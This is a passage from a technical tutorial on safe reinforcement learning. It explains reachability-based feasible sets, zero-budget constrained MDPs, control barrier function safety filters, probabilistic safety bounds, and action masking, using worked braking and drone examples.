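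$$\mathcal{S}_f = \{\, s : \text{some policy keeps } h(s_t) \le 0 \text{ at every } t \ge 0 \text{ when } s_0 = s \,\}.$$

If $x$ is the distance to the wall in metres, the car is in the feasible set when $x \ge v^2/10$. At 30 m, this allows speeds up to about 17.3 m/s.

Each policy also has its own feasible set, which may be smaller. A driver who never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs at least 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, so this driver crashes from 60 m away, where one who brakes hard enough would stop in time. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) warn in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that some papers use "safe set" for what is called the feasible set here.

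### The worst future violation

To find the feasible set, we can ask how bad the worst moment of the future will be if the agent does its best to avoid trouble:

$$V^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

A state is feasible exactly when $V^*(s) \le 0$. For the car, if we set $h = -x$ and treat the wall as a line that the car could cross, then $V^*$ is $v^2/10 - x$, which is how far the car overshoots the line under full braking. At 20 m/s, a car 30 m from the line overshoots it by 10 m. At the same speed from 45 m, $V^*$ is −5, so the car can stop with 5 m to spare.

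The worst moment comes either now or later. If the environment is deterministic, so that an action $a$ leads to a single next state $s'$, this gives a recursive equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max\big\{\, h(s),\ \min_a V^*(s') \,\big\}.$$

The equation for $V^*$ resembles the one for expected total cost, but takes a maximum instead of a sum. It comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that calculates which states a system can be steered away from. The traditional method solves the equation on a grid of states. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and according to Ganai and colleagues, engineers have used the method only on systems with at most six. Reinforcement learning can instead estimate $V^*$ from experience.

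Once $V^*$ is known, it determines which actions are safe:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\, a : V^*(s') \le 0 \,\}.$$

Suppose the driver makes one decision per second and is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s. Coasting for a second leaves 25 m at the same speed, with a value of $40 - 25 = 15$, so coasting is unsafe. Full braking leaves 27.5 m at 15 m/s, with a value of −5. The safe actions are those that brake at about 3.63 m/s² or harder. At 60 m the driver can still coast safely, and at 40 m only full braking is safe.

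Every feasible state has at least one safe action, and a safe action leads to another feasible state, so an agent that starts in the feasible set and takes only safe actions never leaves it. The designer can then maximize reward over the safe actions as in an ordinary MDP. With finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is optimal from every feasible starting state. Under an expected budget, the best policy may have to randomize and may depend on the starting state. Yu and colleagues observe that the agent has to take the safest action only at the boundary of the feasible set, so the car does not have to brake on an empty road.

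Estimating $V^*$ from experience introduces a subtler error. Learning algorithms need a discount factor to guarantee that repeated updates converge to a single answer, and the most common version of the equation is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\big\{\, h(s),\ \min_a V(s') \,\big\}.$$

Ganai and colleagues note in their survey that the formula's solution only approximates the true value. The error can make a state appear feasible when a violation is unavoidable. Suppose $h$ is −1 at every step until an unavoidable violation $n$ steps away, and 1 from then on. The formula gives the present state a value of $2\gamma^n - 1$, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ is negative once the violation is 69 or more steps away. Another version, $\max\{h(s), \gamma \min_a V(s')\}$, converges more slowly but keeps the correct sign, since a positive number multiplied by $\gamma$ stays positive. A violation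 460 steps away then has a value of about 0.01, which an estimate could easily miss.

### Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning

Early work that combined reachability with reinforcement learning mostly produced the safest possible policy and ignored the task. Yu and colleagues published Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL) in 2022 to learn a policy that is both safe and useful. For a policy $\pi$, let $V_h^\pi(s)$ be the worst violation when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. RCRL maximizes expected reward subject to $V_h^\pi(s) \le 0$ at every feasible starting state.

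RCRL uses a Lagrangian method with a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ that depends on the state and is represented by a neural network. The usual multiplier is a single number, which allows safe starting states to offset unsafe ones. RCRL's multiplier rises wherever the predicted worst violation is positive. No policy can bring that prediction down to zero from an infeasible state, so the multiplier there rises to a preset cap, the penalty outweighs the reward, and the policy just minimizes the worst violation. This lets the algorithm start without knowing which states are feasible.

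Yu and colleagues proved that RCRL converges to a locally optimal policy if the problem is finite and the value estimates are updated faster than the policy, and the policy faster than the multiplier. Their experiments used continuous states and neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

In the first experiment, which had a known answer, a point moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 0.5, and both its position and its velocity must stay between −5 and 5. The braking formula again gives the stopping distance, which is $v^2$ at speed $v$, so at speed 2 the point must be at least 4 from the edge ahead. The feasible set that RCRL learned closely matched the one from a standard numerical solver. A planner that used a control barrier function (a hand-designed limit on how quickly the system may approach danger) found a smaller set.

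In the second, more demanding task, a simulated quadrotor, a drone with motors on both sides, had to follow a circle of radius 1 centred at height 1 while staying between heights 0.5 and 1.5. The circle runs from height 0 to height 2, so the drone had to leave it at the top and bottom. Over five training runs, RCRL learned to follow the circle accurately where the height limits allowed, without violating them. The barrier method also avoided violations, but it only flew the drone from side to side. An ordinary Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty earned more reward by breaking the height limits. The tests always began from the same four hovering positions, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the feasible set. The barrier method's caution may also be partly due to its settings, which the experimenters chose by hand.

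The third set of experiments used Safety Gym robots with 76 or 112 state inputs, too many for a grid-based method. RCRL satisfied the constraint better than the other methods and earned a similar or higher reward. But it learns where the boundary is by exploring it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this causes more violations early in training, and their claim of safety applies only to the finished policy.

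A year later, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticized using the worst violation as a training signal. If training removes nine of a policy's ten violations but not the largest, $V_h^\pi$ at the start does not change, so the training signal does not reflect the improvement. RCRL's theory also requires a deterministic environment. In PointButton, a Safety Gym task with moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward than their method, RESPO, but had over three times as many violations.

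### A budget of zero

RESPO replaces the worst violation with the expected total cost, the most familiar quantity in constrained reinforcement learning, and requires it to be exactly zero. Ganai and colleagues prove that, when costs are never negative, a policy has zero expected total cost from a state if and only if it never violates the constraint from there. Even a small positive budget can allow violations.

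One direction is immediate. If no trajectory that the policy can produce contains a violation, every cost is zero, and so is their average.

For the other direction, suppose the expected total cost is zero. Costs are never negative and discount weights are always positive, so no trajectory can have a negative total. If a trajectory with positive probability had a positive total, no other trajectory could offset it, and the expected total would be above zero. So every trajectory with positive probability has a total of zero, and therefore a cost of zero at every step. With continuous outcomes, the same argument shows that violations have probability zero.

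Setting an expected-cost budget to zero closes most of its loopholes. Good trajectories can no longer offset bad ones, and safe starting states can no longer offset unsafe ones. Late harm also violates the budget, because discounting shrinks its cost but leaves it positive. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same fact to identify a policy's feasible set as the states where its expected total cost is zero.

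To apply the result with a threshold $w$ above zero, the designer has to count only the excess, $\max(0, c - w)$, as cost. With $w = 1$, Route B has no excess cost and Route C has an expected excess of $0.01 \times 99 = 0.99$. A zero budget on the excess permits B and forbids C, as the state-wise constraint does. A zero budget on the original cost would forbid both and leave only Route A.

### Why ordinary algorithms struggle at zero

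*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this equivalence to state a "never unsafe" requirement as a CMDP, which existing algorithms can in principle solve. But most of those algorithms were developed for positive budgets, such as the 25 common in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, and they run into several difficulties when the budget is zero.

When the budget is zero, no policy is strictly within it, so the Slater constant is zero and many theoretical guarantees no longer apply. These include the guarantee of no violations during training in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*.

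The learned quantities are also never exactly zero. A typical neural-network policy gives every available action some probability, including the harmful ones. The cost estimates also contain errors, so an estimated cost of 0.001 for a route could mean one fall in 100,000 trips, or that the route is harmless and the network is slightly off. Under a zero budget, an error of that size would rule out a harmless route that a positive budget could still allow.

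When a Lagrangian method has a budget of zero, the true cost can never be under budget, so the multiplier can never fall, even if it has risen too far. Ganai and colleagues tested a common Lagrangian algorithm with a zero budget, and it had few violations but earned almost no reward.

CPO has a different difficulty with a zero budget, because it may have to fall back on its cost-only step at almost every update. Wagner and colleagues give an example in which reaching a junction earns a reward, but one of the two actions there incurs a cost. The best policy always goes to the junction and takes the harmless action. CPO starts with a policy that chooses at random, so going to the junction carries some risk, and the update never makes the agent go there more often. If the initial probability of going is one half, the agent never earns more than half of the best reward.

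Setting the budget below zero is one way to try to force more caution. *AutoCost* (2023) reports that this worked for CPO, which came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1, but its reward fell sharply. No policy can meet a negative limit when costs are nonnegative, so the limit in effect makes CPO keep reducing cost. Negative limits made little difference to a Lagrangian method.

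At each update, SB-TRPO, the algorithm from Wagner and colleagues, computes the largest cost reduction available within the trust region and requires only a fixed fraction of it, which leaves room to improve the reward. The agent can therefore use part of each update to learn to avoid the harmful action at the junction, instead of only learning to stay away from the junction. In finite problems with exact calculations, the cost converges to zero and the reward converges to the best that any zero-cost policy can earn. The practical version uses estimated gradients and guarantees only local improvements. Wagner and colleagues don't address safety during training because they assume that training happens in simulation.

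### When no policy complies

A constraint without exceptions may be impossible to satisfy. If each of the robot's routes has a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal skid, they all violate the state-wise constraint, just as a route that always ends in a fall does. Engineers often model disturbances with a bell curve, which gives some probability to a gust of any strength, so the feasible set may be empty.

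Raising the threshold is a poor remedy. A limit of $w = 100$ would accept the one-in-a-billion skid, but it would also accept a fall on every trip, because $w$ limits the size of a harm and has no bearing on its probability. The designer has to limit the probability instead, which means giving up the guarantee for a chance constraint. Ganai and colleagues show how to calculate the lowest achievable probability $\phi(s)$ of ever violating the constraint from state $s$:

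$$\phi(s) = \max\big\{\, \mathbb{1}[s \text{ is unsafe}],\ \min_a \mathbb{E}[\phi(s')] \,\big\}.$$

The first term is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The strict feasible set consists of the states where $\phi(s) = 0$, and the other states now have a ranking.

Once a violation is certain, the ranking no longer distinguishes between options. For the car 30 m from the wall, $\phi$ is 1 whatever the driver does, so the state-wise constraint treats every option as equally unacceptable, even though full braking halves the speed of the crash and removes three quarters of its energy. The objection that a state-wise constraint does not rank unavoidable violations is therefore correct, and a designer needs a second objective for infeasible states.

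RCRL minimizes the worst violation, while RESPO minimizes the discounted total, so they can rank policies differently. Under RCRL's rule, ten violations of size 1 are better than one of size 5, and so are violations of size 1 that continue forever. Under RESPO's rule, with little discounting, the single violation of size 5 is better than the ten smaller ones. In deterministic problems, an optimal policy under RESPO's rule will return to the feasible set if it can, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1. This is because the total violation keeps growing while the agent stays outside.

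Ganai and colleagues illustrated the difference with the moving point that Yu and colleagues had used, starting it in a state that was safe but infeasible. RESPO brought the point back into the feasible set and RCRL did not. The test favoured RESPO, however, because every violation had a cost of 1. Once a violation was unavoidable, the worst cost was 1 whatever the agent did, so RCRL had almost nothing to minimize.

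A total suits damage that accumulates, and a maximum suits cases where one severe impact is worse than many light ones. Some designers may also want to rank the constraints. In another simulation, Ganai and colleagues had two drones fly through a narrow tunnel without touching the walls, while staying at least 0.5 m apart to avoid colliding and at most 0.8 m apart to keep in radio contact. The researchers gave avoiding the walls the highest priority and radio contact the lowest. The drones never touched the walls and almost always kept their minimum distance, but they exceeded the 0.8 m limit midway through the flight, when one had to wait for the other to go through.

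## Control barrier functions

An agent that takes only safe actions never leaves the feasible set, but calculating that set exactly is impractical for systems with more than a few state variables. A *control barrier function*, or CBF, is a formula that defines a set of states and limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of that set, which is often smaller than the feasible set. Engineers usually build the function into a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and changes any that would be unsafe. The proposed actions can come from a learned policy, including one still in training.

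### How fast the margin may shrink

The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive inside the chosen safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. This is the opposite sign from the $h$ of the previous section, where a positive value meant a violation. Here $h$ is a safety margin. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require the margin to satisfy

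$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$, with a constant *gain* $\kappa$. The margin may then fall quickly when it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero.

Earlier barrier methods never allowed the margin to fall, so they would stop a car from driving towards a wall a kilometre away. The newer condition is much looser. Ames and colleagues prove that if a system never leaves a closed and bounded set, then $h$ satisfies the condition on that set for some $\alpha$.

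A set is *invariant* if a system that starts inside it stays there. With a constant gain, the condition gives $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\kappa t}$, whose right-hand side is never negative, so the set is invariant. For a general $\alpha$, the condition prevents $h$ from falling at the boundary, so the set is invariant by Nagumo's theorem, a classical result on differential equations. If the condition also holds just outside the set, where $h$ is negative, it forces $h$ to rise, which helps the system recover from a small disturbance that pushes it out.

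A digital controller acts in steps, so it needs a discrete version:

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest fraction of the margin that the system may use up in one step. After $k$ steps the margin is at least $(1-\alpha)^k h(x_0)$, which is again never negative. At $\alpha = 0$ the margin cannot shrink, and at $\alpha = 1$ the next state only has to be inside the set.

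### The smallest change to an action

Most barrier filters assume that the state changes according to $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, $f$ describes what happens without one and $g$ describes the action's effect. The rate of change of $h$ is then linear in $u$. If the policy proposes $u_0$, the filter solves

$$\min_{u \in U}\; \|u - u_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

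where $U$ contains the actions that the motors and brakes can carry out. This is a quadratic program, because it minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints (provided that the limits in $U$ are linear too). Computers solve small ones very quickly. According to Ames and colleagues, walking robots and model cars had already run similar programs between 200 and 1,000 times a second.

The filter leaves a proposal alone if it meets the condition. Otherwise it moves the action just far enough to meet it. With one barrier and no actuator limits the answer is a formula, which Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, use to analyse how filtered systems behave. Let $\eta = \nabla h^\top(f + g u_0) + \alpha(h)$ be the amount by which the proposal satisfies the condition. If $\eta$ is negative, the filter applies

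$$u = u_0 - \frac{\eta}{\|g^\top \nabla h\|^2}\, g^\top \nabla h.$$

The discrete condition is harder to enforce. Because $h(x_{t+1})$ is generally not linear in the action, the program may not be convex and may have no fast, reliable solution method (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023, *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*).

### Braking before a wall

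For the car that approaches a wall, a suitable margin is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

$$h = x - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $x$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $b = 5$ m/s² the hardest possible braking. At 50 m and 20 m/s, the car needs 40 m to stop, so $h = 10$ m. If the car brakes at $u$, the margin changes at the rate $v(u/b - 1)$. Full braking holds it constant and coasting reduces it by $v$ metres per second. The barrier condition with gain $\kappa$ then becomes

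$$u \ge b\left(1 - \frac{\kappa h}{v}\right).$$

At a gain of 1 per second, the car must brake at $5 \times (1 - 10/20) = 2.5$ m/s² or harder. At a gain of 2, the required braking is zero, so the filter lets the car coast. The table shows the effect of other gains, including where the filter first brakes a car cruising at 20 m/s.

| Gain (per second) | Braking required at 50 m and 20 m/s | Distance at which braking starts |
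|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.75 m/s² | 80 m |
| 1 | 2.5 m/s² | 60 m |
| 2 | none | 50 m |
| 10 | none | 42 m |

Every gain protects the same set of states and requires full braking when $h = 0$. A low gain spreads the braking over a long approach, while a high gain doesn't restrict the policy until $h$ is close to 0. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a barrier with a higher gain as less restrictive but more myopic.

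A high gain also leaves less time to react. Suppose the filter uses a gain of 2 but updates the action only once a second. It lets the car coast at 20 m/s when the wall is 50 m away, and a second later the car is 30 m from the wall with a margin of −10 m. The continuous condition held at the start of that second but not throughout it. The discrete condition accounts for the whole step, and with one-second steps it requires braking of at least 2.34 m/s² at $\alpha = 1$ and 3.63 m/s² at $\alpha = 0.5$.

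### Adding the filter to a learning agent

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal and colleagues (2018) introduced the linear safety layer, an influential early design. They collected data from random actions and trained a network to predict how an action changes a safety signal, such as the distance to an obstacle, at the next step, using a model that is linear in the action. A final layer on the policy then picks the action nearest to the policy's original choice whose predicted signal is within the limit. This layer uses a formula much like the one above and assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time.

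The layer checks only one step ahead and doesn't limit how fast the signal approaches its threshold. If the signal is the distance to the wall and the car updates its action ten times a second, the layer lets the car travel at 20 m/s until it is about 2 m away. The designer therefore has to supply a signal that accounts for braking distance.

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) presents RL-CBF, a method that uses a barrier condition in its safety filter. RL-CBF starts from an approximate model of the dynamics and estimates the missing part with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The filter allows for that uncertainty, so its guarantee holds with high probability. RL-CBF also builds the filter's earlier corrections into later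 policies, so that exploration starts from corrected behaviour. The paper tests the method in simulations of a pendulum and of cars following one another.

The filter's corrections can make learning harder. At 50 m with a gain of 1, the filter replaces proposals to brake at 0, 1 or 2 m/s² with braking at 2.5 m/s². All three proposals then have the same result, so the agent can't learn which was better. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, identify this as a source of ambiguous value estimates. They add that a filter that switches abruptly to a fallback controller can block the gradients that train the policy. Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the learned action with a known safe one and gives the safe action more weight as the risk rises. The blending also reduces the policy's random exploration near danger.

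Another solution is to make the quadratic program a differentiable layer of the network, so that training can account for the correction. This helps most when the action has several components. For example, a drone near a ceiling can still learn to steer while the layer limits its climb. In the braking example, the action has only one component and the constraint fixes it, so small changes to the proposal still have no effect.

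### A barrier from simulated recoveries

The car has a simple formula for $h$, but a drone with ten state variables does not. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) introduces PS2-RL, which computes $h$ by simulation instead. The method starts with a small base set around a steady state, such as hovering, where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe. A separate backup policy steers the system back to the base set from other states. A state belongs to the protected set if a simulation of the backup policy from that state reaches the base set within a fixed time without breaking the constraint. The value of $h$ is the smallest safety margin along this simulated path, including the margin by which the path ends inside the base set.

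Training has two phases:

1. **Learn to recover.** The backup policy earns $\beta^N$ for reaching the base set safely after $N$ steps, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and nothing if it fails. It therefore learns to recover quickly, which enlarges the protected set.
2. **Learn the task.** A second policy learns the actual task through a differentiable layer. The layer solves a quadratic program with barrier conditions at many points along the simulated recovery.

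The backup policy's own action always satisfies these conditions and respects the actuator limits, so the program always has a solution while the system is in the protected set. The safety theorem covers any task policy, even an untrained one, as long as the system starts in that set. The backup network needs no separate proof of safety, because the filter simulates what it would do. If the backup network is poorly trained, the protected set is smaller and the task policy has less freedom.

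Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks with target paths designed to leave the safe region. A vehicle had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre line while following a path that swings 2.5 m to each side. A drone had to stay below a 3 m ceiling while following a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 m. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 test episodes for each trained policy. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation, followed by the typical distance from the target path.

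| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes; sideways error | Drone: safe episodes; position error |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100%; 0.53 m | 100%; 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100%; 0.97 m | 100%; 1.34 m |
| CBF-RL, explicit barrier function | 100%; 1.75 m | 100%; 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8%; 0.68 m | 100%; 1.99 m |
| High fixed penalty | 100%; 1.11 m | 99.9%; 1.14 m |
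| Lagrangian method | 30.0%; 0.52 m | 58.6%; 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2%; 2.51 m | 70.0%; 10.62 m |

CBF-RL is a later method, distinct from RL-CBF. Its barrier condition for the drone could adjust the thrust but not the rotation, which helps explain its large error. The Lagrangian method followed the vehicle's path as closely as PS2-RL did, but it broke the limit in most episodes.

The learned backup policy accounts for much of PS2-RL's advantage. It could recover the drone from 84% of task-relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed policy. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. In a separate test on the vehicle with a longer recovery time, the protected set covered 98% of the largest possible invariant set on the slice that the researchers checked.

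Removing the layer from the trained drone policy made every episode unsafe, because the policy had learned to fly with the layer in place. Adding the layer only after training kept every episode safe but made tracking 41–45% worse. The layer takes 0.62 milliseconds per decision for the drone, which is fast enough for real-time use. Training the task policy took almost 13 hours on one graphics processor.

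### When the guarantee fails

The theorem behind a barrier filter assumes that the model of the dynamics is correct. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it must brake fully when it is 50 m from the wall. A filter designed for 5 m/s² calculates a margin of 10 m there and requires only half of the assumed maximum braking at a gain of 1, or none at a gain of 2. In both cases the quadratic program is solved correctly, but the car hits the wall. PS2-RL also depends on the model because it uses it to simulate recoveries. Yun and colleagues assume known, deterministic dynamics and leave uncertain dynamics and tests on physical robots to future work.

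If the designer can bound the error, the guarantee weakens gradually as the bound grows. Suppose the discrete condition holds for the expected next margin, and the actual margin is never more than $\delta$ below that expectation. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, show that $h$ then stays above $-\delta/\alpha$. If each error is at most 0.1 m and $\alpha = 0.1$, the car overshoots by at most 1 m, and the designer can compensate by placing the wall 1 m closer in the filter's model. A smaller $\alpha$ increases the worst-case overshoot, because the condition then requires less recovery at each step once the system has left the set.

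The function $h$ must also be valid, meaning that every state in the set has an available action that satisfies the condition. Distance alone is not a valid margin for the car. Its rate of change, $-v$, does not depend on the braking $u$, so the filter cannot enforce the condition by braking. A *high-order* barrier applies the condition twice. It first requires $v \le \kappa x$, the barrier condition for distance, and then treats $\kappa x - v$ as a new margin whose rate of change does depend on braking.

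This still does not account for the strength of the brakes. When $v = \kappa x$, the new margin is zero and the car must brake at $\kappa v$ or harder. With $\kappa = 1$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, that is 20 m/s², four times what the car can do, so the quadratic program has no solution. Lowering $\kappa$ to 0.25 reduces the required braking to 5 m/s². But the car can then drive at 20 m/s only if it is at least 80 m from the wall, which is twice its real stopping distance.

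In 2016, Ames and colleagues called the design of such barriers under actuator limits an open question. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave exact tests for linear systems with linear safety limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. In one example, a point moves along a line with an acceleration between −2 and 2, and one of its five safety limits is $h = x + v + 1 \ge 0$. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, the margin is 0.2, so the point is safe for now, but with a gain of 1 the filter needs an acceleration of 2.6, which exceeds the maximum of 2.

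Raising the gain relaxes the condition, and a gain of 4 would lower the required acceleration to 2. A higher gain does not help at position 1.8 with the same velocity, where the margin is zero and the required acceleration is 2.8 at any gain. The test from Mousavi and colleagues detects such states in advance. For a bounded region, checking the corners is enough because all the conditions are linear. Mousavi and colleagues then halve the first-stage gain of two high-order barriers, which excludes states where the point approaches a limit too fast. With that change, a final gain of at least 7/19 (about 0.37) guarantees a solution everywhere in the smaller set.

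Without such a test, a filter needs a rule for states where the program has no solution. One common approach adds a slack variable, which permits violations of the barrier condition but penalizes them heavily. The program then always returns an action, but the action may not be safe.

### Safe but stuck

A filter that keeps a robot safe can also stop it from finishing its task. Suppose the delivery robot's policy drives straight towards a door on the far side of a round pillar. At the pillar's edge, the filter cancels the forward motion. If the robot, the pillar's centre and the door are exactly in line, no sideways motion remains, so the robot stays there without violating the constraint.

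Mestres and colleagues prove that the resting points a filter adds lie only on the boundary of the safe set. Their location does not depend on $\alpha$ or on which valid $h$ describes the set, so adjusting $\alpha$ cannot remove them. For a robot moving in a plane around a single bounded obstacle, at least one such point exists under the paper's regularity conditions. Some are unstable, so a small disturbance moves the robot away, but others attract it from nearby. In one example with an irregularly shaped obstacle, attracting points remain whichever stabilizing controller the designer chooses. Filters can also produce endless loops or let the state grow without limit. Choi and colleagues show that a filter can keep $h$ nonnegative while state variables that $h$ does not measure diverge.

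The barrier condition does not require progress, but a reinforcement learning agent that trains with the filter has an incentive to go around the pillar, because standing still earns no delivery reward.

### Random disturbances

Permanent safety can be impossible when disturbances have no upper limit. Cosner and colleagues give the example $x_{t+1} = u_t + d_t$, where $d_t$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the system must keep $|x| < 1$. Even the best action, which is always $u_t = 0$, fails about 32% of the time at each step. The chance of staying safe is therefore about 2% over ten steps and zero over an infinite number of steps.

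A barrier function can still limit the probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps. Suppose that $h$ never exceeds some number $B$ and satisfies the discrete condition on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t] \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t).$$

Then, for $\alpha < 1$,

$$\Pr(\text{exit within } K \text{ steps}) \le 1 - (1-\alpha)^K\,\frac{h(x_0)}{B}.$$

The proof uses a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Write $q = 1 - \alpha$ and define

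$$W_t = \frac{B}{q^K} - \frac{h(x_t)}{q^t}.$$

$W_t$ measures danger because it rises when the safety margin $h$ falls. It is never negative during the $K$ steps, because $h \le B$ and $q^K \le q^t$. Under the barrier condition, the expected value of $h$ at the next step is at least $q$ times its current value. Dividing by $q^t$ cancels this permitted decline, so $W_t$ does not rise on average. If the system leaves the safe set, $h$ becomes negative and $W_t$ exceeds $B/q^K$.

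Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole trajectory, states that a nonnegative supermartingale ever exceeds a level $\lambda$ with probability at most $W_0/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = B/q^K$ gives

$$\frac{W_0}{\lambda} = \frac{B/q^K - h(x_0)}{B/q^K} = 1 - q^K\,\frac{h(x_0)}{B}.$$

The bound can be very loose. If the delivery robot passes the staircase in five steps, starts with the largest possible margin and has $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound is 4.9%. Certifying the 1% risk of Route C would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.002 or less. Over 100 steps at $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound rises to 63%. If the robot starts with half the largest margin, the bound is at least 50%, however small the disturbances are.

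Cosner and colleagues obtain tighter bounds with Freedman's inequality, which also uses the variance of $h$ and the largest amount $\delta$ by which $h$ can fall below its expected value in one step. Suppose $h$ starts at 5, cannot exceed 10 and does not fall on average. If its standard deviation per step is at most 0.1 and $\delta = 1$, the bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within 100 steps is about 0.3%, compared with 50% from Ville's inequality. Freedman's inequality requires a finite $\delta$, which generally does not exist for Gaussian disturbances, but it does not require an upper limit on $h$, so it suits margins such as the distance to an obstacle.

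A filter benefits from either bound only if it evaluates the average margin correctly. For the braking car, calculating $h$ at the average next state overstates the average margin, because the stopping distance depends on the square of the speed. If the next speed has a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the average margin is $1^2/(2 \times 5) = 0.1$ m smaller than the margin at the average speed. The 2023 paper by Cosner and colleagues corrects for this effect.

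In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) limit the probability of breaking the barrier condition instead of averaging the margin. If each step satisfies the condition with probability at least $1 - p$, the system stays safe for $K$ steps with probability at least $(1-p)^K$. A designer who does not know the distribution of the disturbances can check the condition by applying Cantelli's inequality to the mean and variance of the next margin, or by using recorded samples. A guarantee based on samples holds only with a stated level of confidence, because the samples may not represent the disturbances well. They also test the method on a physical four-legged robot.

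## Action masking, action replacement and shields

A barrier filter adjusts a continuous action, such as how hard to brake. Many agents instead choose from a short list, such as which corridor to enter or whether to open a valve, and a listed action may have no slightly safer version. The designer can still check each action for safety and allow only those that pass.

### The safety function

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes this check as a *safety function* $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if a verification procedure has confirmed that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

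An action $a$ is verified in state $s$ if $\varphi(s,a) = 1$. A state is verified if it satisfies the constraint and has at least one verified action. The only condition on the safety function is that every possible next state after a verified action is verified.

An agent that starts in a verified state can then stay safe forever, by the same induction as for the feasible set. If the state at step $t$ is verified, it satisfies the constraint and has a verified action, and every state that action can lead to is also verified.

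The condition is circular, because whether an action is acceptable depends on which actions will be available later. Designers can avoid this by first computing an invariant set and accepting an action only if every possible next state lies in it. Alternatively, they can simulate the action followed by a backup manoeuvre, much as PS2-RL simulates recoveries, and accept the action if the manoeuvre ends safely.

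### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to use the safety function. *Masking* removes unverified actions before the policy chooses. *Replacement* substitutes a verified action if the policy's choice fails the check. *Projection* moves a failed choice to the nearest verified action, as the quadratic program in a barrier filter does.

Take the car that is 45 m from a wall at 20 m/s and makes one decision per second. It has to brake at about 3.63 m/s² or harder. Suppose it can only coast or brake at 2, 4 or 5 m/s², so that the last two actions are verified. A masked policy rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

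$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

If the original policy gives braking at 4 m/s² a probability of 0.2 and braking at 5 m/s² a probability of 0.1, masking raises the first to $0.2/0.3 \approx 0.67$ and the second to 0.33. The other methods produce different policies from the same starting point:

| Action | Original policy | Masking | Replacement by full braking | Replacement by a random verified action | Projection |
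|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

All four methods are equally safe at this step. Masking keeps the policy's two-to-one preference between the verified actions. Projection puts most of the probability on the mildest braking that passes verification, so the agent spends much of its training at the edge of the safe set. Random replacement encourages exploration, and a fixed fallback makes the agent try the fallback repeatedly.

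Masking a list of actions requires checking every action on it, whereas replacement with a fallback controller requires checking only the proposed action. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist if the actions are a list of corridors. Masking is hardest when actions are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the whole range of actions to fit inside a box of verified actions, but the box can exclude many safe ones.

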